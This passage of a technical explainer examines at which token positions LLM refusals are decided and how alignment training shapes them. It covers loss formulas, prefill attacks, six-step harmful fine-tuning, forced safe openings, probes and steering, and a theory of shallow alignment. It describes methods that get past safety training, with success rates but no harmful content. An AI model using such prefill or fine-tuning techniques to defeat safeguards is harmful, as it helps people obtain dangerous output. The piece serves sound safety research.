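# Where in a Response Alignment Is Decided, and What Position-Aware Training Changes

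## What does it mean for a decision to happen at a position in a response?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text in small pieces, one after another. Developers first train it to predict text of every kind, then train it again to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Both this second round of training and the behaviour it produces are called alignment. The model writes a refusal piece by piece, even though it looks like a single act to a user, and alignment training can change some places in that sequence far more than others. Researchers are trying to find out which places matter, and whether training that treats them differently makes a model safer.

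In this research, "decision" is shorthand for several distinct facts about a response, each of which needs its own measurement. No part of the network has to correspond to a moment of choice.

### How a model writes a response

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ (counted from the first token the model writes) and $y_{<t}$ everything before it in the response, then the probability of the whole response is a product:

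$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The process only runs forwards. Once "Sure" is on the page, the model cannot delete it; it can only write something after it.

A base model, which has had only the first round of training, continues text without necessarily answering anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then goes on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

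Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, stresses that even an aligned model is still continuing a sequence. A chat template turns the conversation into one string of tokens, with special markers that show who is speaking. The last marker before the response is the assistant header, which signals that the model's turn has begun. Without it, a model may continue the user's message. Some templates instead only mark where the user's message ends. In both cases, position 1 is the first token after the last marker.

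Whoever controls the template can also put text after the header, called a prefill, so that the model has to continue a response it did not start. One ordinary use is to get JSON output, since a response that opens with the first characters of a JSON record will probably continue as JSON. A prefill is also the simplest way to find out what a model does after an opening it would rarely write itself.

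### Three ways of training, and how each loss splits

A loss is a number that training pushes down by adjusting the network's weights, written $\theta$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt with a good response and raises the probability of that response:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one term per token. Suppose a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The terms are about 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22, so about two thirds of the loss comes from the least likely token. Lambert notes that training normally leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write responses and not user queries.

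Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and pick one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected one $y_l$, with the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes its own responses and trains towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. For one sampled response the quantity to push down is:

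$$L_{\text{RLHF}}=-r(x,y)+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the log ratio at token $t$, meaning the log-probability that the model in training gives the token minus the log-probability that the reference model gives it. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which can be split by token, but the score is one number for the whole response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out this mismatch in *From r to Q*: the reward model treats the response as a single action, while the optimisation runs token by token. In practice the score is given at the last token. The simplest algorithms multiply it by the sum of the per-token gradients (the directions in which each token's log-probability rises), so a comma gets the same credit as a token that settled the outcome. More complex algorithms estimate, at each token, how much reward is still to come.

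Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train on the comparisons directly. Write $\rho(y)$ for the sum in the RLHF penalty above, which adds up a response's log ratios token by token. The loss is then:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

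The loss compares two sums over tokens, one for each response. Because the $\sigma$ is outside those sums, the loss is not a sum of token losses. But its gradient is a sum of token terms, multiplied by a weight that all the tokens in a pair share and that grows when the model ranks the pair wrongly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that every token in both responses contributes, with no masking in the middle. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) splits the same sum to give each token its own score.

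In all three formulas position is only an index of summation. Nothing in them tells training to work harder on the opening or to leave the ending alone. Whether the resulting change is even is something researchers have to measure, and the usual instrument is per-token KL divergence. It compares the next-token probabilities of two models at one position, after the same preceding text:

$$D_t=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

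The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two models agree exactly. It depends heavily on the preceding text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, computed the sum along harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards. Their curves show how much alignment changes a model's behaviour when a harmful answer is already under way. They do not measure the change along the aligned model's own refusals.

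### Scoring a response

Someone also has to decide which responses count as harmful, and two sets of test requests recur in this literature. AdvBench has 520 short instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. It was released in 2023 with a paper on attacks, and many later studies reused it to test refusal, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). HEx-PHI has 330 instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories. Qi, Zeng and colleagues built it from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Its categories range from malware to political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so a score on it partly measures compliance with the two companies' rules as they stood in 2023. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*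 (2026).

The harmfulness rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response when nobody is attacking the model. When somebody is, this share is called the attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Harmful responses and refusals need not add up to 100%, because a response can be vague, off topic or harmlessly helpful. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and it is the obvious drawback of pushing refusal too far. Which requests count as harmless is not always clear. The test collection *Eval - Overrefusal* labels a request for a short story about a drug dealer who gets caught as harmless, but a request for an AI-written, "plagiarism-free" university paper as controversial.

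The simplest way to score a response is keyword matching, in which a script searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found errors in both directions. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, a model wrote one concluding that there was no link, and the script counted it as harmful because it contained none of these phrases. The script counted another response as safe even though it explained how to attack a website before closing with a remark that doing so was illegal and unethical.

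An alternative to keyword matching is to give GPT-4 the policy, the request, the response and a rubric, and ask it for a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. The two methods can differ by more than ten percentage points. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on ten harmful examples, keyword matching flagged 77% of its responses, while GPT-4 gave 89% of them the top score. When the model was instead trained for one pass over a harmless instruction dataset, keyword matching flagged 45% and GPT-4 gave 32% the top score. Part of the gap arises because the GPT-4 figure counts only responses that score 5, although those that score 4 also contain prohibited content.

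Other judges are classifiers trained for the job, such as WildGuard. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) counts WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts. *GuidedBench* goes further by listing, for each question, the things and actions that a successful answer must contain.

The choice of scorer affects where in a response the decision appears to happen. Refusal phrases mostly come at the start, and a keyword test counts a response that apologises and then complies as a refusal. Keyword scoring therefore tends to make the opening appear to decide the whole outcome.

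### Four things "where" can mean

Someone who locates a refusal at the third token may mean that training changed the probabilities there. Per-token KL divergence measures that.

The claim may instead be about the outcome. At any position, the finished response has some chance of being harmful, given the text so far. The outcome is settled once that chance stays at, or very near, zero or one. To estimate that chance, a researcher cuts the response off at that position, has the model finish it many times and calculates the share of finished responses that are harmful.

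The claim may instead be about what an observer can read from the network's internal states. A small classifier, often called a probe, takes the activations at one position and predicts how the response will end. Lambert describes a similar model for mathematics problems, the outcome reward model, which estimates at every token the probability that the finished answer will be correct. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain information about the ending, but not that anything the model writes later depends on that information.

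Lastly, the claim may be about intervention, meaning the last position at which someone can still reverse the outcome by inserting text, replacing a token or altering the activations.

These can differ even in a simple model. Suppose a base model answers a harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. After "Sorry" it always refuses. After "Sure" it writes some preamble, and at position 20 it begins either instructions or vague generalities, with equal probability. The instructions become usable only at position 150, where the crucial detail appears. Alignment training then cuts the probability of "Sure" to 1% and changes nothing else.

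Training changed the probabilities only at position 1, where the KL divergence between the aligned and base models is about 2.2 nats; it is zero at every other position. But when a response begins with "Sure", whether it will be harmful isn't settled until position 20, where the two models behave identically. A probe on the assistant header, before the response begins, would be right 99.5% of the time if it always predicted "harmless". Among responses that begin with "Sure", however, no probe could be right more than half the time before position 20, because the sampling program draws the token there at random. If that token leads to a harmful response, an outside monitor that cuts the response off at position 100 still prevents the harm, long after sampling has settled what the model would do on its own.

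Some theory suggests that the first two of these should agree. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that in an ideally trained model the log ratio at a token, times $\beta$, equals the token's own reward plus the change it makes in the expected value of what follows. Such a model would also have shifted the probabilities at position 20, because the choice there affects the reward, but the toy model's training stopped before reaching that ideal.

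### The two-factor case

Qi, Panda and colleagues give the starkest version. Take a harmful response $h$ with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Its probability has two factors:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,\,h_1)$$

Training can drive the first factor to zero and leave the second at one. The product is then zero, so $h$ will never appear in a test that sends requests and reads the replies. The result is the same for a model in which both factors are zero. Only prefilling the response with $h_1$ distinguishes the two models, because the first then completes the harmful response every time and the second never does.

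We can ask what a model would write after text it has zero probability of producing, because the network computes next-token probabilities for any text it receives. In ordinary probability theory, asking what follows an event of probability zero makes little sense. Real models also don't assign any text a probability of exactly zero. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is one, $h$ has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 independent samples.

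Harmful answers can open in many ways, so the probability of a single response doesn't measure the whole risk. The total probability of harm is the average of each first token's chance of leading to harm, weighted by that token's probability. In the toy model, training lowers this total from 45% (0.9 × 0.5) to 0.5% (0.01 × 0.5), which would look like a great success on a standard benchmark. With "Sure" as a prefill, the probability of harm is 50% both before and after training.

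Qi and colleagues call alignment shallow when it changes the base model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens. The finding that real refusals are largely settled in those tokens makes the two-factor case less artificial than it looks. The same algebra applies at later positions, so one can split $h$ after any number of tokens $k$ and ask how large $\pi(h_{>k}\mid x,\,h_{\le k})$ still is. Deep alignment keeps that factor low for every $k$, or at least up to a large one, so it concerns how a model continues text that it would almost never produce by itself.

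## How much of a refusal is settled in the first few tokens?

Real refusals resemble the two-factor case because so many open the same way. Qi and colleagues tested two aligned models on the HEx-PHI requests. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Newer models still tend to open refusals with stock phrases, though the wording varies more. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 of the 91 refusals Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to one set of harmful requests began "I'm sorry, but I". Its detector follows a response for as long as the opening matches a list of known refusal phrases. On a wider set of 2,650 prompts, the detector missed 20% of Qwen2.5's refusals, about 10% of those from the newer Qwen3.8-27B, and under 3% of those from Llama-3.1-8B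 and Gemma-4-12B. Most of the missed refusals began with a deflection, pushback or wording that wasn't on the list. When not under attack, the models almost never started to comply and then declined. Only 4.3% of the missed refusals did so, which is under 1% of all refusals.

### Forcing a refusal on a base model

To test whether a refusal's usual opening words help produce the refusal or only predict it, Qi and colleagues prefilled base models' responses with refusal phrases. Without a prefill, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests. The rate was 14.4% after "I apologize", 8.1% after "I am unable", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma-7B base model, the same phrases lowered the rate from 85.4% to 14.1%, 3.9% and 1.0%, respectively.

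So the opening does affect the outcome, and an intervention at the very start of the response is enough to reverse it. The experiment can't show where alignment training changed anything, because these models never had any. It does establish that there is an easy way to produce refusals. Text that begins by declining usually goes on declining, and a model learns that pattern in pretraining, so alignment training would only have to make the opening likely.

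There are two reasons to be cautious about the 2.1%. First, a base model that apologises and then goes off topic is scored as safe. Second, the result depends heavily on the wording. The longer phrase works much better than "I apologize" alone, probably because an apology can lead into an answer, while "I cannot" hardly can. On this evidence, it takes a phrase of several tokens, not just the first, to determine whether the model refuses.

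### Where training changed the probabilities

The observation that aligned and base models differ mostly at the start of a response predates the work on refusals. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared three pairs of base and aligned models with 7 billion parameters, one from the Mistral family and two built on Llama-2. They had the aligned model answer 1,000 instructions, always taking its most probable token, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's top choice in 77.7% of cases and among its top three in 92.2%.

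The tokens that ranked lower, between 5% and 7% of the total depending on the pair, were mostly stylistic words such as "Thank", "Here" and "However". Words such as "cannot" and "sorry" were also common among them. Factual content mostly wasn't. For example, when one answer named a breed of dog, the base model would have picked the same name. The KL divergence fell as the response went on, and soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. Exceptions occurred near the end, where aligned models often add a reminder beginning with "Remember".

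Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that alignment mainly teaches a style of answering. That may be right for ordinary questions, but the share of changed tokens is a poor guide to how much they matter. The single token "cannot" can turn a set of instructions into a refusal. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found something similar when it compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly competition mathematics. Even at positions where the probabilities had moved most, the tokens the trained model preferred had usually ranked high in the base model already.

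For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the KL divergence on the harmful answers Qi and colleagues used was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

The curves from the two studies mean different things because the studies followed different texts. Lin and colleagues followed the aligned model's own responses, so a low value late in the response means that the base model continues an aligned beginning much as the aligned model would. This fits the forced refusals above. In the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues followed, a low value late in the answer means that the aligned model continues a harmful beginning much as the base model would.

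The second measurement uses text that an aligned model rarely writes, so its values from position 2 onwards are relevant to attacks but not very informative about normal use. This limitation doesn't affect position 1, where the divergence is the same whichever answer is used, because no response text precedes the first token.

The decline in divergence over the response is also weaker evidence than it looks. As a response gets longer, the preceding text narrows the choice of next word, so two models tend to agree more. Lin and colleagues saw divergence fall on ordinary answers as well. Some of the decline on harmful answers would probably appear even if safety training had acted evenly along the response.

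A large change in the first token's probabilities also doesn't have to affect the outcome. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this on school mathematics by forcing each of the 20 most probable first tokens in turn and checking whether the finished solution was correct. With the base version of Gemma4-31B, correctness fell from 70.0% after the most probable token to 55.3% after the twentieth. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on a single first token, yet it did about equally well after any of the 20. Training had greatly changed the probabilities at position 1, but correctness had come to depend less on which token appeared there. Researchers therefore have to test outcomes to find out whether such a change matters.

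### Starting an aligned model on a harmful answer

For each request, Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first tokens of a harmful answer, had the model finish it, and counted how many of the results were harmful. Almost none were harmful without a prefill. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty, and 57.0% with forty.

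This measurement comes closest of any on these models to tracking when the outcome is settled. Nearly three quarters of the total increase comes with the first five tokens, and the last twenty add about one percentage point. Refusal looks almost certain before the response begins, but it is less than 50% likely by the tenth token.

But the curve levels off at 57%, so more than four in ten responses didn't count as harmful even after forty tokens of harmful text. Some of these may be recoveries. Others may be poor answers, since the Llama-2 base model, which has no safety training, reached only 68.6% without a prefill. The prefills also came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they weren't in Llama's own style, and forty tokens is only a sentence or two. Other researchers have since used far longer prefills.

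Qi and colleagues argued that random sampling can move a response off its stock refusal opening and onto a harmful path, even when nobody has written a harmful opening for it. In support, they reported that repeated attempts under varied sampling settings got harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests. Howard and colleagues' results suggest that straying is usually less serious than this. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, to 2.0 and sampled responses to prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused when it always chose the most likely token. Of these samples, 43% left the original opening within four tokens. About half of those, or roughly a fifth of all samples, no longer matched any known refusal phrase. Yet about 93% of the samples for this model and benchmark were still coherent refusals, so most of the samples that strayed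 must have refused in other words.

Across seven models and three benchmarks, 84% to 98% of refusals remained refusals at this temperature. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, at least one of ten samples was a coherent response that didn't refuse. Some of these responses were harmless, because the models had also refused some harmless prompts.

The two results are compatible. When the stock phrase is removed, the request is still there and still makes other refusals likely. A harmful prefill removes the phrase and also supplies several tokens of an answer for the model to continue.

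### Undoing alignment in six steps

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove refusals altogether, and Qi and colleagues studied which positions in the response it changes. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per weight update. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, when the model had seen each example only three or four times.

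The retrained model then answered the HEx-PHI requests. Along those answers, its probabilities diverged most from the original aligned model's over the first few tokens. The initial loss and its gradient on the training examples were also largest there, so the opening received the strongest push from the start of training.

This measurement uses text the retrained model writes itself, so it is less artificial than the one along GPT-3.5's answers. But the divergence curve alone can't rule out that the smaller changes at later positions may also have contributed to the 87.9% attack success rate. Qi and colleagues got better evidence by holding the opening nearly fixed during fine-tuning, which kept attack success low.

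All of these experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and early 2024. They show that these widely used models had shallow alignment, but the percentages may not hold for the much larger and more heavily trained systems of 2026.

### Safe openings as a defence

If the opening has so much influence, forcing a safe one should make a model safer. Two 2025 studies tried this on somewhat newer models and got different results.

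*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating websites or running code. It found that fine-tuning on harmless tasks made models more willing to do harmful ones. Gemini-2.0-flash, for instance, completed 50% of the harmful coding tasks before fine-tuning and 78% after, while its refusals fell from 20% to 3%. The researchers then made fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begin every response with "I can't".

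| Agent | Measure | No forced opening | "I can't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Harmful tasks refused | 0.0% | 100% |
| Web | Harmful tasks completed | 76.2% | 0.0% |
| Web | Harmless tasks completed | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| Code | Harmful tasks refused | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Code | Harmful tasks completed | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Code | Harmless tasks completed | 84.3% | 46.8% |

Two words were enough to determine the web agent's whole response. The coding agent mostly carried on regardless, completing almost half of the harmful tasks after writing that it couldn't. Its completions fell by a modest 15 percentage points, and even that overstates the effect, because refusals rose by less than 9. Part of the fall was probably due to failed attempts. When a response is mainly code, an English sentence at the top may have little effect on what follows.

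The phrase also made the model much worse at harmless tasks, because it commits the model to refusing before the request has influenced the response. Hahm and colleagues got better results by having another language model propose openings and keeping the one that scored best on both refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones. On average, these openings raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68.3% for web agents and 44.6% for coding agents, and lowered performance by 1.8%.

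*One Trigger Token Is Enough* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) forces only the first token of each response. The method collects the opening tokens of an aligned model's refusals, then starts every new response with one of them. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, that token is nearly always "I", which opened all of its refusals to a sample of AdvBench requests. The model generates the rest of the response normally.

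They tested the defence against eight published attacks. On Vicuna-7B, an early model with weak safeguards, it cut the success rate from 98% to 0% for an attack that adds an optimised suffix to the request, and from 100% to 6% for one built on nested fictional scenes. These figures rely on keyword matching, which may overstate the effect of a defence that steers responses towards stock refusal phrases. But the harmfulness scores GPT-4 assigned also fell, from 4.88 to 1.08 out of 5 for the suffix attack. The average quality of answers to harmless requests fell only slightly, from 4.03 to 3.91 out of 5 for Vicuna and from 4.11 to 4.05 for Llama-2.

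*SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, includes a measurement that helps explain why a word as neutral as "I" works. On harmful requests, Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token. On harmless requests the probabilities were far more spread out, and the most likely first token, "Here", averaged only 0.26. In practice, then, refusals usually begin with "I". But "I" can also begin an offer to help, so the response can still go either way at position 2, and the results of Gu and colleagues suggest that it usually goes the right way. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first token is itself the decision. Forcing "I" blocks the affirmative opening that many attacks depend on, and the content of the request then determines whether the model refuses.

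This would also explain why the defence does badly against an attack that rewrites the request and embeds it in another task. The attack still succeeded in 46% of attempts on Vicuna, down from 100% without the defence. If the rewriting hides what is harmful about the request, a response that starts with "I" is likely to continue into a helpful answer.

### Signals before the first response token

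For the request to have this influence, the network must already carry some information about it when the response begins. The network computes the probabilities for position 1 from its activations at the last prompt token, where several groups have looked for signs of the coming refusal.

The most recent result comes from Howard and colleagues, who tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would refuse. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 on every model. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) In the third sense of "where", then, the refusal can be read from the activations before the model generates any of it.

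Near-perfect prediction doesn't show that the model has decided by then, and it is less surprising than it sounds. The probe was predicting responses in which the model always takes its most probable token, so nothing is random and the prompt fixes the outcome from the start, regardless of what the network computes internally. And if nearly all refusals begin with the same words, a probe that only detects the coming "I'm sorry" will predict refusals very well.

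*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a refusal probe in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and found that it was detecting the opening the model was about to write. Those refusals concerned facts beyond the model's knowledge cutoff, not harmful requests, and nearly all of them opened with the same phrase. The same explanation could apply to refusals of harmful requests wherever their openings are as uniform.

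*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's markers. The comparison was most useful when the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Accepted harmful requests had activations similar to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but similar to those of other accepted requests by the end of the prompt. Refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. The activations therefore seem to carry separate signals for whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it, and the two don't always match.

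Zhao and colleagues tested whether the signals affect the model's behavior by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. The harmfulness vector was the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding either this vector or the corresponding one for refusal made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers added a question after the request about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it unchanged.

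*LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) also found that the signals are distinct, with the direction for judging a request safe nearly at right angles to the direction for answering it. But *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks can suppress both the harmfulness and refusal signals before the model writes anything, so the harm signal may not survive an attack.

However, the harmfulness signal may reflect which token the instruction ends with. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly measured a harm direction at the instruction's last token. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token could explain what the measure picked up. In that dataset, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, and the researchers dropped the measure. This casts doubt on any result that rests only on how activations cluster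 at that position. The steering test of Zhao and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because there is no obvious reason why a vector that encoded only the final token would change a model's answer about harm.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged when they trained models to accept harmful requests. If the signal is real, such fine-tuning may change how a model responds to a harmful request without removing the information that the request is harmful.

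### From the prompt to the opening

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied how the signal in the prompt loses influence once a response has started badly. Prefilling the response with a short affirmative opening reduced refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. Refusals fell less in two larger models, from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

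A probe at the last prompt token separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all the models, with or without the prefill. It could hardly do otherwise, as Kwon points out. The prefill comes after the prompt, and in these networks later tokens can't affect the activations of earlier ones. The more informative finding is that the requests the model went along with had scored just as high for harmfulness as those it normally refused. (The near-perfect separation is itself partly a matter of phrasing. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous and dangerous ones in a different style, the probe's score fell to 0.79.)

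Kwon weakened the prefill so that the model refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with 29. The strength of the harm signal then predicted which requests the model would refuse, but only moderately, with scores of 0.63 to 0.72. So the signal still has some effect, but a strong enough opening overrides it.

Kwon then tried to reverse the outcome from inside the network, the fourth sense of "where". One experiment measured the average difference between Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations when it was refusing and when it was complying after a prefill, then added this difference to the activations during new responses. Adding it over the early part of the response restored refusals to 74%, almost as many as adding it throughout (78%). Adding it only at the first generated token restored 13%, and adding a random vector of the same size restored none. Results were similar for Phi-3-mini, which is from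 a different model family. The outcome can therefore still be reversed after the first token, but this requires changing the activations over several tokens.

In a related experiment that added only the harm direction, refusals reached 42% when it was added to the early part of the response but only 6% when it was added to the late part, even at double strength. The window covered the prefill and only 18 generated tokens, so the late part began after about the seventh generated token. The experiment doesn't show whether an intervention at token 100 could still turn a response into a refusal, or whether inserting text would work where adding this vector fails.

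Kwon also cut the connections from the prefill to the first nine generated tokens. This raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while cutting equally strong connections to other parts of the prompt had no such effect. The same cut in the base model, which has no safety training for the prefill to override, reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Most of the prefill's effect therefore comes from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given.

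## Why does ordinary training change the opening most?

None of the three training losses refers to position, so the concentration at the opening must come from the training text and how the model responds to it. Qi and colleagues give the simplest explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates responses that people wrote, and people don't naturally write responses that start to carry out a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, the model writes the responses itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it hardly ever gets a low reward for continuing one.

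Two papers look for a mathematical explanation. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) argues that training acts only at positions where whether the response will be harmful is still undecided. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the later words of a refusal are already so predictable that training on them changes very little.

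### Expected harm, token by token

Young assumes a function that gives every finished response a harm score between 0 and 1. Partway through a response the score is uncertain, but it has an expected value, which is the average over all the ways the model might go on, weighted by their probabilities. After $t$ tokens this conditional expected harm is:

$$h_t=\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_t]$$

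If the score can only be 0 or 1, $h_t$ is simply the chance that the response will turn out harmful.

Suppose a model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.8 and "Sure" with probability 0.2. Harm never follows "Sorry", but after "Sure", the second token makes the response harmful with probability 0.9. Expected harm before the response begins is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. It drops to 0 if the model writes "Sorry" and rises to 0.9 if it writes "Sure". After "Sure", the second token moves it to either 1 or 0.

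The average of the two values after the first token, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.18. At every position, a single token can raise or lower expected harm, but the average change is zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Now write $\Delta_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$ for the change at position $t$. The final score is the starting value plus all the changes. Because each change averages zero whatever came before it, changes at different positions are uncorrelated, and their variances add up. The average squared change at a position is what Young calls its harm information, $I_t$:

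$$I_t=\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2],\qquad \text{Var}(\text{Harm})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I_t$$

For the example, the two values are:

$$I_1=0.8\,(0-0.18)^2+0.2\,(0.9-0.18)^2=0.1296$$

$$I_2=0.2\,\big[0.9\,(1-0.9)^2+0.1\,(0-0.9)^2\big]=0.0180$$

The first token accounts for 88% of the total variance of 0.1476. No token after the second affects the score, so the harm horizon is at position 2.

### From harm information to gradients

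To reduce harm, training needs to know how expected harm changes when the weights change. Young proves that this gradient splits exactly by position:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The second quantity in the covariance is the score function, which is unrelated to harm scores. It is the direction in which to move the weights to make a given token more likely. If some candidate tokens lead to more expected harm than others, the covariance gives a direction that favours the safer ones. The covariance is zero when all candidates lead to the same expected harm, so the position then contributes nothing.

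The proof starts from a standard identity, in which the gradient is the average of the harm score multiplied by the score function of the whole response. Both are sums over positions, so their product has one term for every pair of positions. If the change in expected harm comes before the token, it is already fixed when the token is sampled, and the token's score function averages to zero. If the change comes after the token, the change averages to zero. The terms for two different positions therefore vanish, and only those that pair a position with itself remain.

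Suppose training can adjust the log-odds of each of the two choices in the example separately. Expected harm rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144 with the log-odds of "Sure", and at a rate of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018 with the log-odds of the harmful second token. The training gradient is therefore eight times as large for the first choice as for the second.

Beyond the harm horizon, the gradient is exactly zero because $h_t$ no longer depends on the token. Simple RLHF algorithms still adjust the probability of a late token, such as a comma, in each response, but these adjustments cancel out over many responses.

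Harm may also tail off gradually, with no sharp horizon. For this case, Young proves that the squared size of the gradient at a position is at most a constant times the harm information $I_t$. The actual value can be far below this bound. In the example, the square root of $I_t$ falls by a factor of 2.7 from the first position to the second, while the gradient falls by a factor of eight.

The last step connects the gradient to the KL curves. Young's objective adds the KL divergence from the base model to $\lambda$ times expected harm. This is the RLHF objective with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. When $\lambda$ is small and each position has its own parameters, the divergence at position $t$ after training is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$. Positions with no harm information ($I_t = 0$) therefore keep the base model's probabilities.

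Young takes this to explain the curves that Qi and colleagues measured, but the theoretical and measured divergences are different quantities. The theoretical one is an average over text that the trained model writes, while the measured one is computed on harmful answers from a different model. In the example, the text after "Sure" has a weight of at most 0.2 in the theory and 1 in the measurement.

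### Rare openings and settled outcomes

Young concludes from these results that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective, so more data or better optimisation would not make alignment deeper. In Young's view, deeper alignment requires a different objective, such as one that also penalises failing to recover. This conclusion is too strong, because a late position can have a weak gradient for two different reasons.

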